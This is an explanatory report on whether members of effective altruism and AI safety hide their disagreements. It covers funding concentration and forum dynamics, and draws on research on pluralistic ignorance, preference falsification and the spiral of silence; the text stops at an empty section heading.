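# Self-censorship and pluralistic ignorance in effective altruism and AI safety

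## The communities, their funders and their forums

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe. Members of both communities have said, often anonymously, that they hide disagreements for fear of losing jobs, grants or standing, and that many colleagues privately agree with them.

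A hypothetical researcher lives on a one-year grant to study the inner workings of language models. Eight months in, she doubts that this kind of research will ever make a powerful AI system safe. The people in her office seem to take its value for granted, and she assumes that the funder who will decide on her renewal does too. When someone at lunch asks what she thinks of the field, she talks about her latest results. If she is hiding her doubts because of the possible consequences, she is self-censoring. An observer could not tell whether she is the only doubter at the table or whether half the table shares her doubts and each doubter wrongly assumes that the others believe in the research. The second case is roughly what psychologists mean by pluralistic ignorance.

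### Two communities that share people and money

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that runs much of the movement's shared infrastructure, describes effective altruism as combining "compassion and care with evidence and reason". Shultz (2026) dislikes the movement but quotes this definition in fairness to it in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. In practice, the movement's members give to malaria prevention, campaign for farm animals and work on risks from AI and pandemics.

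AI safety grew up partly inside effective altruism. Effective altruists favour causes that are important, tractable and neglected, and AI risk scored well on all three when few others took it seriously. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that the field would probably not exist in its current form without the movement. Still, plenty of AI safety researchers work in universities, governments and companies and have no tie to effective altruism. Anthropic is the AI company with the closest links to the movement. Nearly 30 of its employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group together. But Anthropic had 5,300 employees by November, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes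 for a charitable windfall*.

Effective altruism has no membership roll, so its size depends on what counts as taking part. Li (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, counted about 58,000 people who took at least one active step into CEA's programmes in 2025, such as reading several pages of its introductory website. About 10,000 of them engaged repeatedly, through courses, regional conferences or regular use of the forum, and about 4,900 reached the level of EA Global, the selective main conference. By a separate and rougher measure, around 2,700 recent alumni of the programmes were making significant contributions, mostly in jobs that CEA recognises as high-impact. The forum thread *What is the size of the EA community?* records an older estimate of similar scale by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, which put the community in 2020 at 6,500 active members (90% interval 4,700 to 10,000)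 and 2,315 highly engaged ones. So the people whose hidden opinions are at issue probably number in the thousands.

AI safety is smaller still. Its organisations employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 2025 total, roughly 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate leaves out many academics who do safety work without calling it that, and it probably includes some staff at broad institutes who mostly do other work.

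Entry into AI safety is competitive. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, admits 4 to 7% of applicants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Fellowships of this kind were on course to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, around twice the number of full-time posts in the field a year earlier. With so much competition for jobs, a researcher has reason to worry that voicing honest doubts will give her a reputation for being difficult, even if no employer would hold them against her.

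### Who pays

Most of the money for AI safety passes through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Coefficient's staff find and investigate the grants and the couple's foundation pays for most of them. Good Ventures can also decline to fund work, and in 2024 it withdrew from several causes. A grantee who worries about giving offence may therefore have the two donors in mind as well as a programme officer.

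Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, the most in its history. A little over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, so Good Ventures supplied roughly four-fifths. Spending on technical AI safety more than tripled in a year, from $46 million to $157 million.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest that relies partly on guesswork, is the best recent list of funders for the field as a whole. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $550 million, of which Coefficient gave $400 million, or nearly three-quarters.

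| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Share of listed total | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 72% | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $30M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M |

These shares are approximate and could be too high or too low. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and Coefficient's figure covers only the grants it has made public. If the expectations for 2026 hold, Coefficient's share will fall to about 56% while its spending more than doubles. That forecast is doubtful, because Coefficient's chief executive warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically during the year.

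How much a critic has to fear from one funder depends a good deal on the critic's cause. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, and describes it as the main or only funder of farm animal welfare and of the groups that promote effective giving. In global health, by contrast, the Gates Foundation alone grants about 8.5 times as much as Coefficient each year, and governments give too, so a malaria charity that fell out with Coefficient could apply to other funders.

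In October 2025, a few weeks before it took its current name, Coefficient Giving wrote that it and Good Ventures accounted for "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and invited other donors to correct its blind spots. It added that many of its top grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source.

For an individual researcher, the alternatives to Coefficient are small. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, but it gave only about $3 million by the bulletin's estimate and was warning of delays in 2026. Manifund, which moved about $6 million in 2025, lets several independent grantmakers each decide alone and publishes everything. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose stated priorities include efforts to restrict AI, such as speed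 limits and off-switches. A sharp critic of the AI companies might do better there than elsewhere. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications, so a researcher's standing among people the grantmakers already know may matter as much as any proposal.

The Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly another very large source of funding, until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Charities that had planned around its promised grants did not receive them, and some that had already been paid faced demands to return the money. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's best-known supporters, to 25 years in prison for fraud. The collapse damaged the movement's reputation and left both communities relying on Open Philanthropy again, while many members were asking why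 nobody had warned about FTX, or why any warnings had been so quiet.

The next large source of funding is likely to be people who work at AI companies. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard puts at $112 billion at the offering price. By comparison, Coefficient has directed about $8 billion since 2014. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares. Very little of this money has reached charities yet, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of it may never arrive. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that established funders such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to the price of AI companies.

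With more donors, recipients should find it easier to risk offending any one of them. It is less clear whether these donors will differ much in outlook. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder, warns of groupthink because the staff of many watchdog organisations already share a worldview with Anthropic's employees. It cites a forum user's prediction that donors from the industry will hesitate "to bite the hand that feeds them". Some recipients have tried to guard against this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Donors' financial interests also do not determine their opinions. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, has said publicly that he worries the company is moving too fast for society to control, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest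 I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

### Where people argue

Most of the written debate takes place on the EA Forum, which CEA runs, and LessWrong, an older site for discussion of rationality and AI that belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure. Both organisations are also involved in grantmaking. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* mentions that CEA has taken over EA Funds, the home of the Long-Term Future Fund. Lightcone now runs Lightcone Commons, a platform that evaluates applications on behalf of donors. A cautious writer could hesitate to post for this reason, whether or not anyone at either organisation ever connects a post with an application.

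Readers use karma votes to judge whether a post or comment is worth reading, and these votes move it up or down the page. Comments also have an agreement score, so readers can reward a good argument even if they reject its conclusion. Users cannot see how any other individual voted. Votes from users with more karma count for more in both scores, so a score of 100 does not mean that 100 people voted in favour.

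In May 2026, Dan Braun complained on LessWrong that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition" (Braun 2026, *Dan Braun's Shortform*). The comment was warmly received, with 152 karma and an agreement score of 100. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research organisation Redwood Research, replied that work on the inner mechanisms of models had probably been bad for the field, because of what its researchers could have done instead. Shlegeris was publicly expressing, under his own name, a doubt close to that of the invented researcher at lunch. His reply got 24 karma and an agreement score of 5. It is good evidence that a person can say such a thing on LessWrong, though it tells us less about what a junior researcher with four months of funding left feels able to say.

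Silence on a forum is, by itself, weak evidence of self-censorship. According to Li's figures, 11,419 people logged in to the EA Forum in 2025, but only 1,798 read at least 20 posts and also wrote a post or comment. Most people use a forum to read, and someone with nothing to hide may go years without posting or commenting.

People who do post can choose how much of their identity to reveal. A real-name account ties a claim to a person with a career, so others can check the claim and remember if it turns out to be false. A pseudonymous account hides its owner's legal name but builds a track record over months or years, which the owner could damage. A burner account is used for only one or a few posts and isn't tied to a lasting identity. Writers who say they fear retaliation often use burners, and the group that called for sweeping reform of effective altruism in 2023 also wrote anonymously.

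How much anonymity weakens a post depends on what the post contains. Readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it. Mathematicians, for example, accepted a proof about permutations from an unknown user of the message board 4chan and credited it to "Anonymous 4chan Poster". A report that an employer punished someone for speaking is harder to judge, because the details that would let a reader check it are often the ones that would identify the writer. Burner accounts also prevent readers from knowing how many people share a complaint. Five accounts with the same grievance may belong to five frightened employees or one angry person, and members of these communities have been caught posing as several people at once.

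### Private view, public statement and perceived group view

Everything on the forums is a public statement, meaning something a person says where others can hear or read it. A person's private view is what she believes and would say if saying it had no consequences. Her perceived group view is what she thinks the rest of the group believes.

Suppose the researcher privately gives her line of work a 20% chance of ever making a powerful system safe, but at lunch she calls it promising. She guesses that her colleagues would put the chance at 70%. The gap between her private estimate and what she says is a matter of candour. It counts as self-censorship, or something stronger, only if she is worried about how others will react; she might instead be unsure of her own judgement or tired of the subject. Her guess about her colleagues determines how far she feels from the group, and it may be right.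 Checking it would require learning what they privately think, which cannot be established from their posts or lunch remarks because each of them may be choosing words as carefully as she is.

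## What pluralistic ignorance is and how it is measured

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group, such as the researchers in an office, misjudge each other's views in the same direction. A single researcher misjudging her colleagues' views does not qualify.

### Crowds and fraternities

In *Social Psychology* (1924), Floyd Allport sought to explain why people in a crowd of five thousand are more excited than people in a crowd of five hundred, even though they can see only those near them. He supposed that they imagine the people they cannot see reacting as they themselves do. He called this habit social projection, and the accompanying sense of general agreement the impression of universality. The impression was an illusion if the agreement did not exist. Newspapers could create the same illusion in readers at home. In one of Allport's examples, the press made much of a mile-and-a-half-long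 petition for lower streetcar fares that was taken to the State House by truck, though one man could have carried it in a wheelbarrow.

Allport wrote that public opinion exists only in individual minds, which "can only conjecture what the general consensus is". People then support whatever they think the consensus is. Allport thought this had increased support for Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, because voters and legislators found it hard to oppose what they felt was the view of nearly all morally minded citizens.

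The term "pluralistic ignorance" appeared seven years later. In *Students' Attitudes* (1931), Katz and Allport reported on a survey at Syracuse University, which had set aside two hours for all its students to fill in a questionnaire. According to Rice's *Review of Students' Attitudes by Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport*, 3,510 students answered anonymously.

The best-known result, as *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes it, is that most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to keep them out. The members who were open to admission were a majority but believed they were a minority.

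Katz and Allport's own summary is hard to reconcile with this. They reported that no more than 5% of students were willing to admit Black students to their fraternities and rooming houses, and that only 7 to 9% would admit Turkish, Hindu, Chinese or Japanese students. Fraternity members often explained their votes by pointing to public opinion or the reputation of the house instead of their own feelings. If those explanations were sincere, the members were tolerant people who misjudged each other, which is roughly Miller's version. Katz and Allport were more suspicious of them. In a passage that Murphy quotes in *Pluralistic Ignorance*, they wrote that members had an exaggerated idea of how universal the attitude was, but also that loyalty to the house let them "rationalize their own personal prejudices". The study that gave the concept its name may therefore describe a majority who were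 prejudiced themselves and used public opinion or the house's reputation as an excuse.

The same doubt applies to a manager at a research organisation who says she would happily hire an outspoken critic but her colleagues would never accept it. She may be right or wrong about them, and she may also be describing her own attitude.

### Drinking at Princeton

The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, who wrote the 2023 review, published a cleaner test in 1993. They asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they felt with alcohol, on a scale from 1 (not at all comfortable) to 11 (very comfortable), and then how comfortable the average Princeton student was. On average, the students rated themselves 5.3 and the average student just above 7, according to Nautilus' *This Psychological Concept Could Be Shaping the Presidential Election*.

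Students as a group cannot be less comfortable with drinking than their own average, though any one student may well be. So if the respondents answered honestly and were typical of the campus, their guesses about the average student were too high by about 1.7 points. The researchers could work this out from the students' own answers, without any outside record of what Princeton students really thought.

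Prentice and Miller ran four studies and found the pattern in all of them. Students thought they were less comfortable with drinking than even their own friends were. Over a semester, the male students' attitudes moved towards what they mistakenly took to be the norm, while the women's did not. Students who felt further from this supposed norm also felt more alienated from campus life. That last result is a correlation, and alienated students might be quicker to assume that everyone else is different.

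Students on other campuses make similar errors about how much their peers drink. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* describes research with more than 75,000 students at 130 American colleges and universities, where the norm was in most cases far lower than most students thought. The researchers had a stake in this result because they wanted colleges to publicise the true figures. Still, a pattern found on so many campuses is unlikely to be specific to Princeton.

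### The definition, with numbers

The Princeton comparison gives the definition that Miller uses, which is a difference between two averages:

**Pluralistic ignorance = mean perceived group view − mean private view**

Reed College's *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?* adds that the difference should be statistically significant, meaning too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

Suppose five members of an organisation rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they support a norm against criticising funders in public. Each then guesses the group's average rating.

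| Member | Private view | Guess of group average | Guess minus own view | Guess minus true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| E | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Mean | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The group's real average is 2.8, but its members estimate it at 3.9, so the gap is 1.1 points. A positive gap means the group overestimates support for the norm. Gaps can also be negative. For example, most people believe in human-caused climate change, but *What we think others think and do about climate change* describes how people can collectively underestimate that consensus. The study collected data from 3,653 adults in 11 countries.

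Only a group can have pluralistic ignorance. Member A is right that the group supports the norm more than she does, since she is at 2 and the true average is 2.8, but she overestimates the difference. Nobody could tell from her answers alone that she had made a mistake. The error is visible only in the answers of all five members together, because they place themselves on average 1.1 points below the group's average, which is impossible.

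Some writers use the term for an individual's mistake. A management paper, *Pluralistic ignorance*, defines it as a person's mistaken belief that others hold the opposite opinion. Sargent and Newman (2021), in *Pluralistic Ignorance Research in Psychology*, are closer to Miller and describe group members who mistakenly think that others differ systematically from themselves. The distinction matters for testimony because a forum user who writes "I thought I was the only one" is reporting one person's surprise, which doesn't establish whether the group was wrong about itself.

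The formula also doesn't require a hidden majority. If 70% of a group privately back a policy and the average guess is 90%, the group overestimates support by 20 percentage points, even though most members do back the policy. A survey could therefore show that effective altruists underestimate dissent without showing that most of them dissent. That result would be enough for critics who say that "many" colleagues agree with them, but critics who say "most" also need to know the share who privately agree.

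The false consensus effect is the tendency to think others are more like oneself than they are. Psychologists detect it as a positive correlation between people's own views and their estimates of others' views. In the table, this correlation is perfect because each guess equals 2.5 plus half the member's own rating. The five members therefore show both pluralistic ignorance and false consensus. Miller stresses that the two can occur together, because pluralistic ignorance is about the average guess, while false consensus is about how guesses vary from person to person.

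The gap and the correlation can also occur separately. If the same five people had guessed 2.4, 2.4, 2.9, 2.9 and 3.4, the correlation would still be perfect, but the guesses would average 2.8. Each member would lean towards her own view, and the errors would cancel out. If all five had guessed 3.9, the gap would be 1.1 with no correlation. It is reasonable for members to lean somewhat towards their own views, since a member's own opinion is some evidence of what the group thinks.

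False uniqueness is harder to separate from pluralistic ignorance, because researchers usually measure it as a difference between averages too. The term normally refers to people's tendency to rate themselves above the general population on desirable traits, such as driving skill or honesty. If most effective altruists said in a survey that they were more open to criticism than the average effective altruist, the gap would look like pluralistic ignorance but might show only that people flatter themselves. The gap is stronger evidence of pluralistic ignorance when respondents rate themselves less favorably than their peers.

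### How a group comes to misjudge itself

In a large organisation or movement, nobody can observe everyone, so people judge the group by the members they notice, who may not be typical. Miller illustrates this with a 1972 study by Korte at Vassar College, which then had a liberal ethos. Students overestimated how liberal their peers were on many social and political issues. Korte attributed this to a vocal and conspicuous minority of the most liberal students and faculty. People who defend the side that represents the group's values speak more often and more loudly, so everyone else hears a skewed sample. Self-flattery does not explain the result well, because students saw themselves as less liberal than their peers at a college that prized liberal views.

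Similarly, studies of prisons found that the guards and inmates with the most hardline attitudes were likely to regard themselves as spokesmen, and that both groups came to overestimate their own members' hostility to the other side. Another researcher, studying a vegetarian college dormitory, traced part of the residents' error about support for strict eating rules to a single, very visible vegan.

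Pluralistic ignorance can arise without anyone hiding an opinion. A minority can sincerely voice its views while most people simply have no wish to speak. Visible people can also sound more orthodox than they feel because they are speaking for the group. In a study of schoolteachers, few supported a strict, distrustful approach to controlling pupils, but most believed that most of their colleagues did. The researchers suggested that teachers feel obliged to present a united front.

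This could easily happen on the EA Forum, where most users only read, so the opinions they see come from a small, talkative part of the movement. Readers will overestimate agreement if committed defenders of the movement's priorities write the most, and discontent if people with grievances do.

People at a lunch table or in a classroom, on the other hand, can all see each other. They can still be misled, because they hide their doubts and take other people's calm at face value. For example, students who cannot follow a lecture often keep their hands down for fear of asking a stupid question. Each of them sees no other hands and concludes that the rest have understood.

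Miller and McFarland recreated this situation in the laboratory in 1987. They gave participants a confusing assignment and let them go to the experimenter for clarification. Those who didn't go said they were afraid of embarrassment, but they thought the other participants had stayed away because they weren't confused. According to Miller, this is one of the few attempts to create pluralistic ignorance on purpose instead of finding it after the fact.

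People who hide their feelings can fail to realize that others are doing the same. One reason is that they feel their own fear of embarrassment directly but can only infer it in others, so they come to believe they are more prone to it than other people. Another is the illusion of transparency, the tendency to overestimate how much of one's inner state others can see. In one experiment, people who tried to hide that they were drinking something disgusting thought they had been less successful than they were. Similarly, a confused student believes that she looks confused, sees that her classmates look composed, and concludes that they must feel different.

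The illusion also affects people who try to hint at what they think. Managers, for instance, overestimate how clearly they have delivered negative feedback, but not positive feedback. The researcher from the start of this report might tell her lunch companions that her field "still has some open questions" and feel that she has almost said what she thinks. They may hear only ordinary scientific modesty. If two colleagues then answer with equally faint hints, all three can leave believing that nobody else shares their view.

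The two processes can reinforce each other. A loud minority gives people a false idea of the group, and some of them go quiet or play along, which misleads others. The spiral of silence theory, covered in the next section, builds on this sequence. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) describe a similar cycle in which people who avoid talking about an issue misjudge their peers' views and then talk about it even less.

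If effective altruists misjudge what others in the movement think because they rely on a few prolific writers, meeting more members at conferences should correct the mistake. More meetings could reinforce it, though, if those members are also holding back their opinions.

None of this shows that the error is common in effective altruism or AI safety. Miller notes that people in the aggregate are usually very good at estimating how common beliefs and actions are, and that researchers have mostly found pluralistic ignorance by chance instead of predicting where it would occur. *Sources of Pluralistic Ignorance*, a recent review, finds little systematic work on what causes the error. It could arise in a movement with prominent leaders, scarce jobs and an active forum, but surveys are needed to show whether the movement's members have made it.

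### When the gap misleads

A survey to measure pluralistic ignorance needs only two questions, one about the respondent's own view and one about what they think the group's view is. The result can still mislead in at least three ways.

**The respondents may not be typical.** Suppose 300 people in a community of 1,000 privately doubt its main strategy. If 35% of the doubters and 15% of everyone else answer a survey about dissent, 105 people from each group respond, so half of the respondents are doubters. Even if every respondent correctly guesses that 30% of the community has doubts, the survey will show a 20-point gap between private doubt and perceived doubt.

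Syracuse largely avoided this problem by giving its questionnaire to the whole student body. Surveys of effective altruists and AI safety researchers, such as the AE Studio survey discussed in a later section, rely on volunteers. Their organisers can compare respondents with what they know of the wider community, for example by age, job or seniority, but these comparisons cannot show whether people with doubts were more willing to reply.

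**People may be guarded even in their private answers.** Katz and Allport's questionnaire was anonymous, but they worried that students might still give answers that protected their self-esteem. They let students skip any question and tried to word the sensitive ones to invite candour. They got a surprising number of confessions to cheating in examinations. They also rejected the idea that a student tells his roommate his real opinion and his professor a fiction, since both statements have a meaning in his behaviour. A survey of private views tries to record something close to what a student would tell his roommate, but it may record what he would tell a professor.

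Guarded survey answers can create or hide a gap between what people report about themselves and what they believe about others. The Society Pages discusses a survey in which 21.1% of students said they had drunk alcohol 10 to 29 times in the past month, while students believed that over half of their peers drank that often. It notes that the students may have under-reported their own drinking, in which case their beliefs about others could be closer to the truth. The Princeton result has the same weakness, because the students' picture of the campus would have been accurate if they had understated their own comfort with alcohol by about 1.7 points.

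In a community where people fear for their jobs, the distortion may well go the other way. Suppose that each of the five members in the table suspects the survey is not really anonymous and reports one point more support for the norm than she feels. The private average rises from 2.8 to 3.8. The guesses about the group stay at 3.9, since guessing that others support the norm carries no risk. The gap shrinks from 1.1 to 0.1, and the survey shows almost no pluralistic ignorance because the members were afraid to answer honestly. A small gap is therefore weak evidence against hidden dissent unless the respondents had good reason to trust the survey. Respondents may also overstate their doubts if doubt makes them seem independent-minded, in which case a large gap is weaker evidence of hidden dissent than it looks.

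**Respondents may have a different group in mind.** In campus surveys, women tend to report a larger gap than men between their own drinking and the typical student's. One possible reason is that they picture a man when they read "the typical student".

The phrase "the effective altruism community" is even vaguer. One respondent may think of the people at her local meetup, another of the writers with the most karma on the forum, and a third of the heads of the largest organisations and the staff of Coefficient Giving. Suppose that a community's leaders support a norm at 3.9 on average and its ordinary members at 2.8. If members read a question about "the community" as a question about its leaders and answer correctly, the survey will show the same gap of 1.1 as in the table. The Vassar students may instead have heard a vocal minority and wrongly concluded that everyone agreed with it, which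 would produce the same two averages.

A better survey would ask separately about groups such as "people who attended EA Global this year" and "grantmakers at the largest funders", and would collect private views from both. The answers for the two groups could differ. A researcher who keeps quiet because she thinks her colleagues would disapprove has less reason to do so if most of them share her doubts. But if she is worried about her grant renewal, the funder's view is the one that matters, and she may have judged it correctly.

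## What self-censorship is and how silence spreads

People self-censor when they withhold a view they think is relevant because of what others may think of them or do to them if they voice it. A researcher who hides her doubts from a funder for this reason is censoring herself even if she has judged the funder's view correctly. Unlike pluralistic ignorance, self-censorship depends on one person's reason for keeping quiet.

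### Other reasons for silence

People who read a forum without posting may not be withholding an opinion. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) mentions that some come to learn and others find that someone has already made their point. Other reasons for not posting are closer to self-censorship.

Suppose a junior researcher doubts a research programme, then learns that several experienced colleagues examined the same objection and rejected it. If she concludes that she was probably wrong, she no longer has an objection to censor. But she is censoring herself if she remains unconvinced and keeps quiet because she expects to look naive. She may find it hard to tell which she is doing, because "they must know something I don't" can be a good reason to change her mind or an excuse for keeping quiet.

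Someone who learned of a problem from a confidential document may stay silent because she promised to. A biologist may leave a method out of a paper because a reader could use it to make a weapon. She is worried about how others might use the method, not how they might treat her, which is why the definition has to specify reactions to the speaker. The same distinction applies to tact. A reviewer may avoid telling a grieving colleague that his last paper was weak in order to spare him, but she is self-censoring if she keeps quiet so that he will go on liking her. Other people stay silent because they have no time to write, since a serious critique of a funder's strategy could easily take a week of unpaid work.

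A thought experiment separates most of these cases. If each person had an untraceable channel that took as much effort to use as an ordinary post, the biologist's method would still be dangerous, the promise would still bind, the colleague would still be hurt, and the busy person would still be busy. But the person who feared for her reputation or her grant would have a new reason to speak. Motives are often mixed, though. Someone who dreads the replies will find other things to do, and can then truthfully say she never had the time. A survey that asks whether people have ever held back an opinion, but not why, will count all of these cases.

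### Saying what one does not believe

The researcher at the lunch table not only kept quiet about her doubts but also called her field promising. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the idea to explain why some revolutions take almost everyone by surprise.

In Kuran's model, everyone publicly sides with either the government or the opposition, and each person adds up two things:

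**Value of a public position = reputation gained from it + integrity kept by it**

Reputation covers rewards and punishments from other people, and a side can reward its supporters better when it has more of them. Integrity falls as a person's public position moves away from their private view, which Kuran defines as the position they would take in a secret ballot. The sum leaves out any benefit from changing the government, because one ordinary person's support hardly affects the outcome. Similarly, a forum comment will rarely change a funder's strategy, but it may change what the funder thinks of the commenter.

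Because reputation depends on how many others people expect to take their side, expectations alone can keep a disliked government in place. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody publicly opposes the government at first, and the tipping point is an expected opposition share of 20%. If people expect a smaller share, too few find it worth joining, and the opposition's support falls back to nothing. If they come to expect a larger share, the keenest opponents switch sides, the less keen follow as the numbers grow, and eventually everyone joins. A change in private views does not have this effect by itself. Even when Kuran supposes that a fifth of the population favours the opposition as strongly as possible, nobody switches, because each of them would be going first.

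Iran is Kuran's most detailed case. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. In December 1978, the month before the Shah left Iran, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled leader of the opposition, were still looking for somewhere he could live after April, when France would no longer let him stay.

On this theory, calm is poor evidence that people are content, but it is no evidence of hidden discontent either, because a movement whose members sincerely agree looks just like one whose members are all pretending. A secret ballot could tell them apart. The New Republic's *Private Truths, Public Lies*, a review of Kuran's later book on the subject, adds that secrecy has a drawback, since exposing people's judgements to public scrutiny is sometimes valuable. Burner accounts have the same drawback for their readers.

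### Why loyal members stay silent

Kuran's model does not explain why a group would punish an opinion. Loury (1994) argues in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* that listeners treat a statement as evidence about the person who makes it. Loury thinks this is often reasonable, because listeners cannot check every claim and so want to know whether the speaker shares their aims or is trying to manipulate them.

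The argument's premises are that the members most faithful to the group's values are generally those who most want to stay in good standing, and that everyone knows the group shuns people who say certain things. If both are true, someone who says those things anyway is less likely than average to be faithful, because a faithful member would have had more to lose.

Suppose a community has 90 loyal members and 10 disloyal ones who don't share its values, and all 100 notice the same flaw in its strategy. If half of each group mentions the flaw, 5 of the 50 critics, or 10%, are disloyal. The community then starts to shun people who mention it. Four of the disloyal critics still speak, since they care little about being shunned, but only one of the loyal critics does. Now that 80% of the critics are disloyal, listeners who suspect a critic of disloyalty are usually right, which gives loyal members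 who agree with the critics even more reason to keep quiet.

This can continue without anyone being malicious or irrational. Loury's *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* later described it as a coordination failure. If all 90 loyal members spoke at once, criticism would no longer be a sign of disloyalty, but none of them gains by speaking alone. Loury compares this to Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good because people hoard sound coins and spend debased ones. Moderates likewise keep their opinions to themselves for fear of being mistaken for zealots. Loury warns that a group can end up on a disastrous course that many members thought was a bad idea from the start.

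One of Loury's examples is the 1980s campaign for American universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Few administrators openly argued that a university could do more good through educational exchanges. The apartheid government was the most visible proponent of the argument that sanctions would hurt black South Africans, so anyone who repeated the argument risked sounding like its ally. Helen Suzman, who had spent a lifetime fighting apartheid, also opposed sanctions, but American activists did not take her seriously. An AI safety researcher who thinks her field exaggerates a particular risk is in a similar position if the people best known for saying so dismiss the whole field.

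If Loury is right, people whose loyalty is beyond doubt should be able to say more. This may partly explain why Buck Shlegeris could criticise a popular line of research on LessWrong under his own name. But a good reputation did not protect Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, who had a long record as an opponent of Nazism and a supporter of Israel. He had to resign in 1988 after a speech that described, too vividly for his audience, how ordinary Germans had admired Hitler. Loury concedes that the case doesn't exactly fit the theory, because some of the audience may have known that Jenninger was no Nazi sympathiser. The theory also wouldn't apply to a group that honours its critics, and whether effective altruism does so is part of the dispute.

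### The spiral of silence

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German opinion researcher, set out a broader theory in 1974, which she called the spiral of silence. She argued that people who think they are in the minority speak less because they fear isolation. Others then hear the opinion less often and conclude that it is rarer than it is, and some who share it go quiet too. The theory allows for exceptions, including the "hardcore" people discussed in *A Spiral of Silence for Some* (Matthes, Rios Morrison and Schemer, 2010), who express their opinions whatever the climate of opinion. If these are the only dissenters anyone hears, the rest of the group may take them to be typical dissenters.

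The evidence for the theory is fairly consistent, but the average effect is small. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018), a meta-analysis, combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between thinking that others agree and expressing a political opinion. If half of a group thought they were in the majority and half of the group spoke up, this would mean that 55% of those who thought they were in the majority spoke, compared with 45% of those who thought they were in the minority. The effect was no weaker online. The largest correlation, 0.34, was among people talking with family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected their own lives. On the same assumptions, the shares would be 67% and 33%. Communities whose members work and socialise together may be closer to the larger correlation, but it may not apply to what members say to funders.

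A correlation like this can arise without fear, because outspoken people may assume that others agree with them (false consensus). It also does not show a spiral, which has to develop over time. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, notes that few studies have tested that part of the theory. His own study used three rounds of a survey about unemployment and found that changes in the perceived climate of opinion went together with changes in people's willingness to speak, as the theory predicts.

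Zhao and colleagues studied a setting closer to the EA Forum by surveying members of twelve political communities on Reddit about their willingness to post on disputed topics. The topics came from a language model, and members confirmed that each was acceptable in their community, so that the study would not count rule-breaking opinions as silenced ones. In 439 responses, people who thought they held a minority opinion stayed silent 72.1% of the time and were half as likely to post as people who thought they were in the majority. By these figures, people who thought they were in the majority also stayed silent more than 40% of the time, so feeling outnumbered can explain only part of the 72.1%.

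Participants were also less likely to upvote posts that voiced minority opinions. Reddit doesn't normally show who cast a vote, so fear of other members is a weak explanation. Whatever does explain it may also account for some of the missing posts. People were more willing to share minority opinions in communities they saw as diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more content. The researchers had expected stricter moderation to help, because it protects people from personal attacks.

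*How do personal opinions relate to online expressions* (2024) gives better evidence about causes because it randomly assigned participants to a progressive, conservative or mixed online discussion. Conservatives were less likely to express their opinions among people who disagreed with them than among people who agreed, and more likely to say something that differed from what they believed. Progressives showed neither effect. Being among people who disagree can therefore make some people stay silent or misstate their views.

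### One speaker or a hundred

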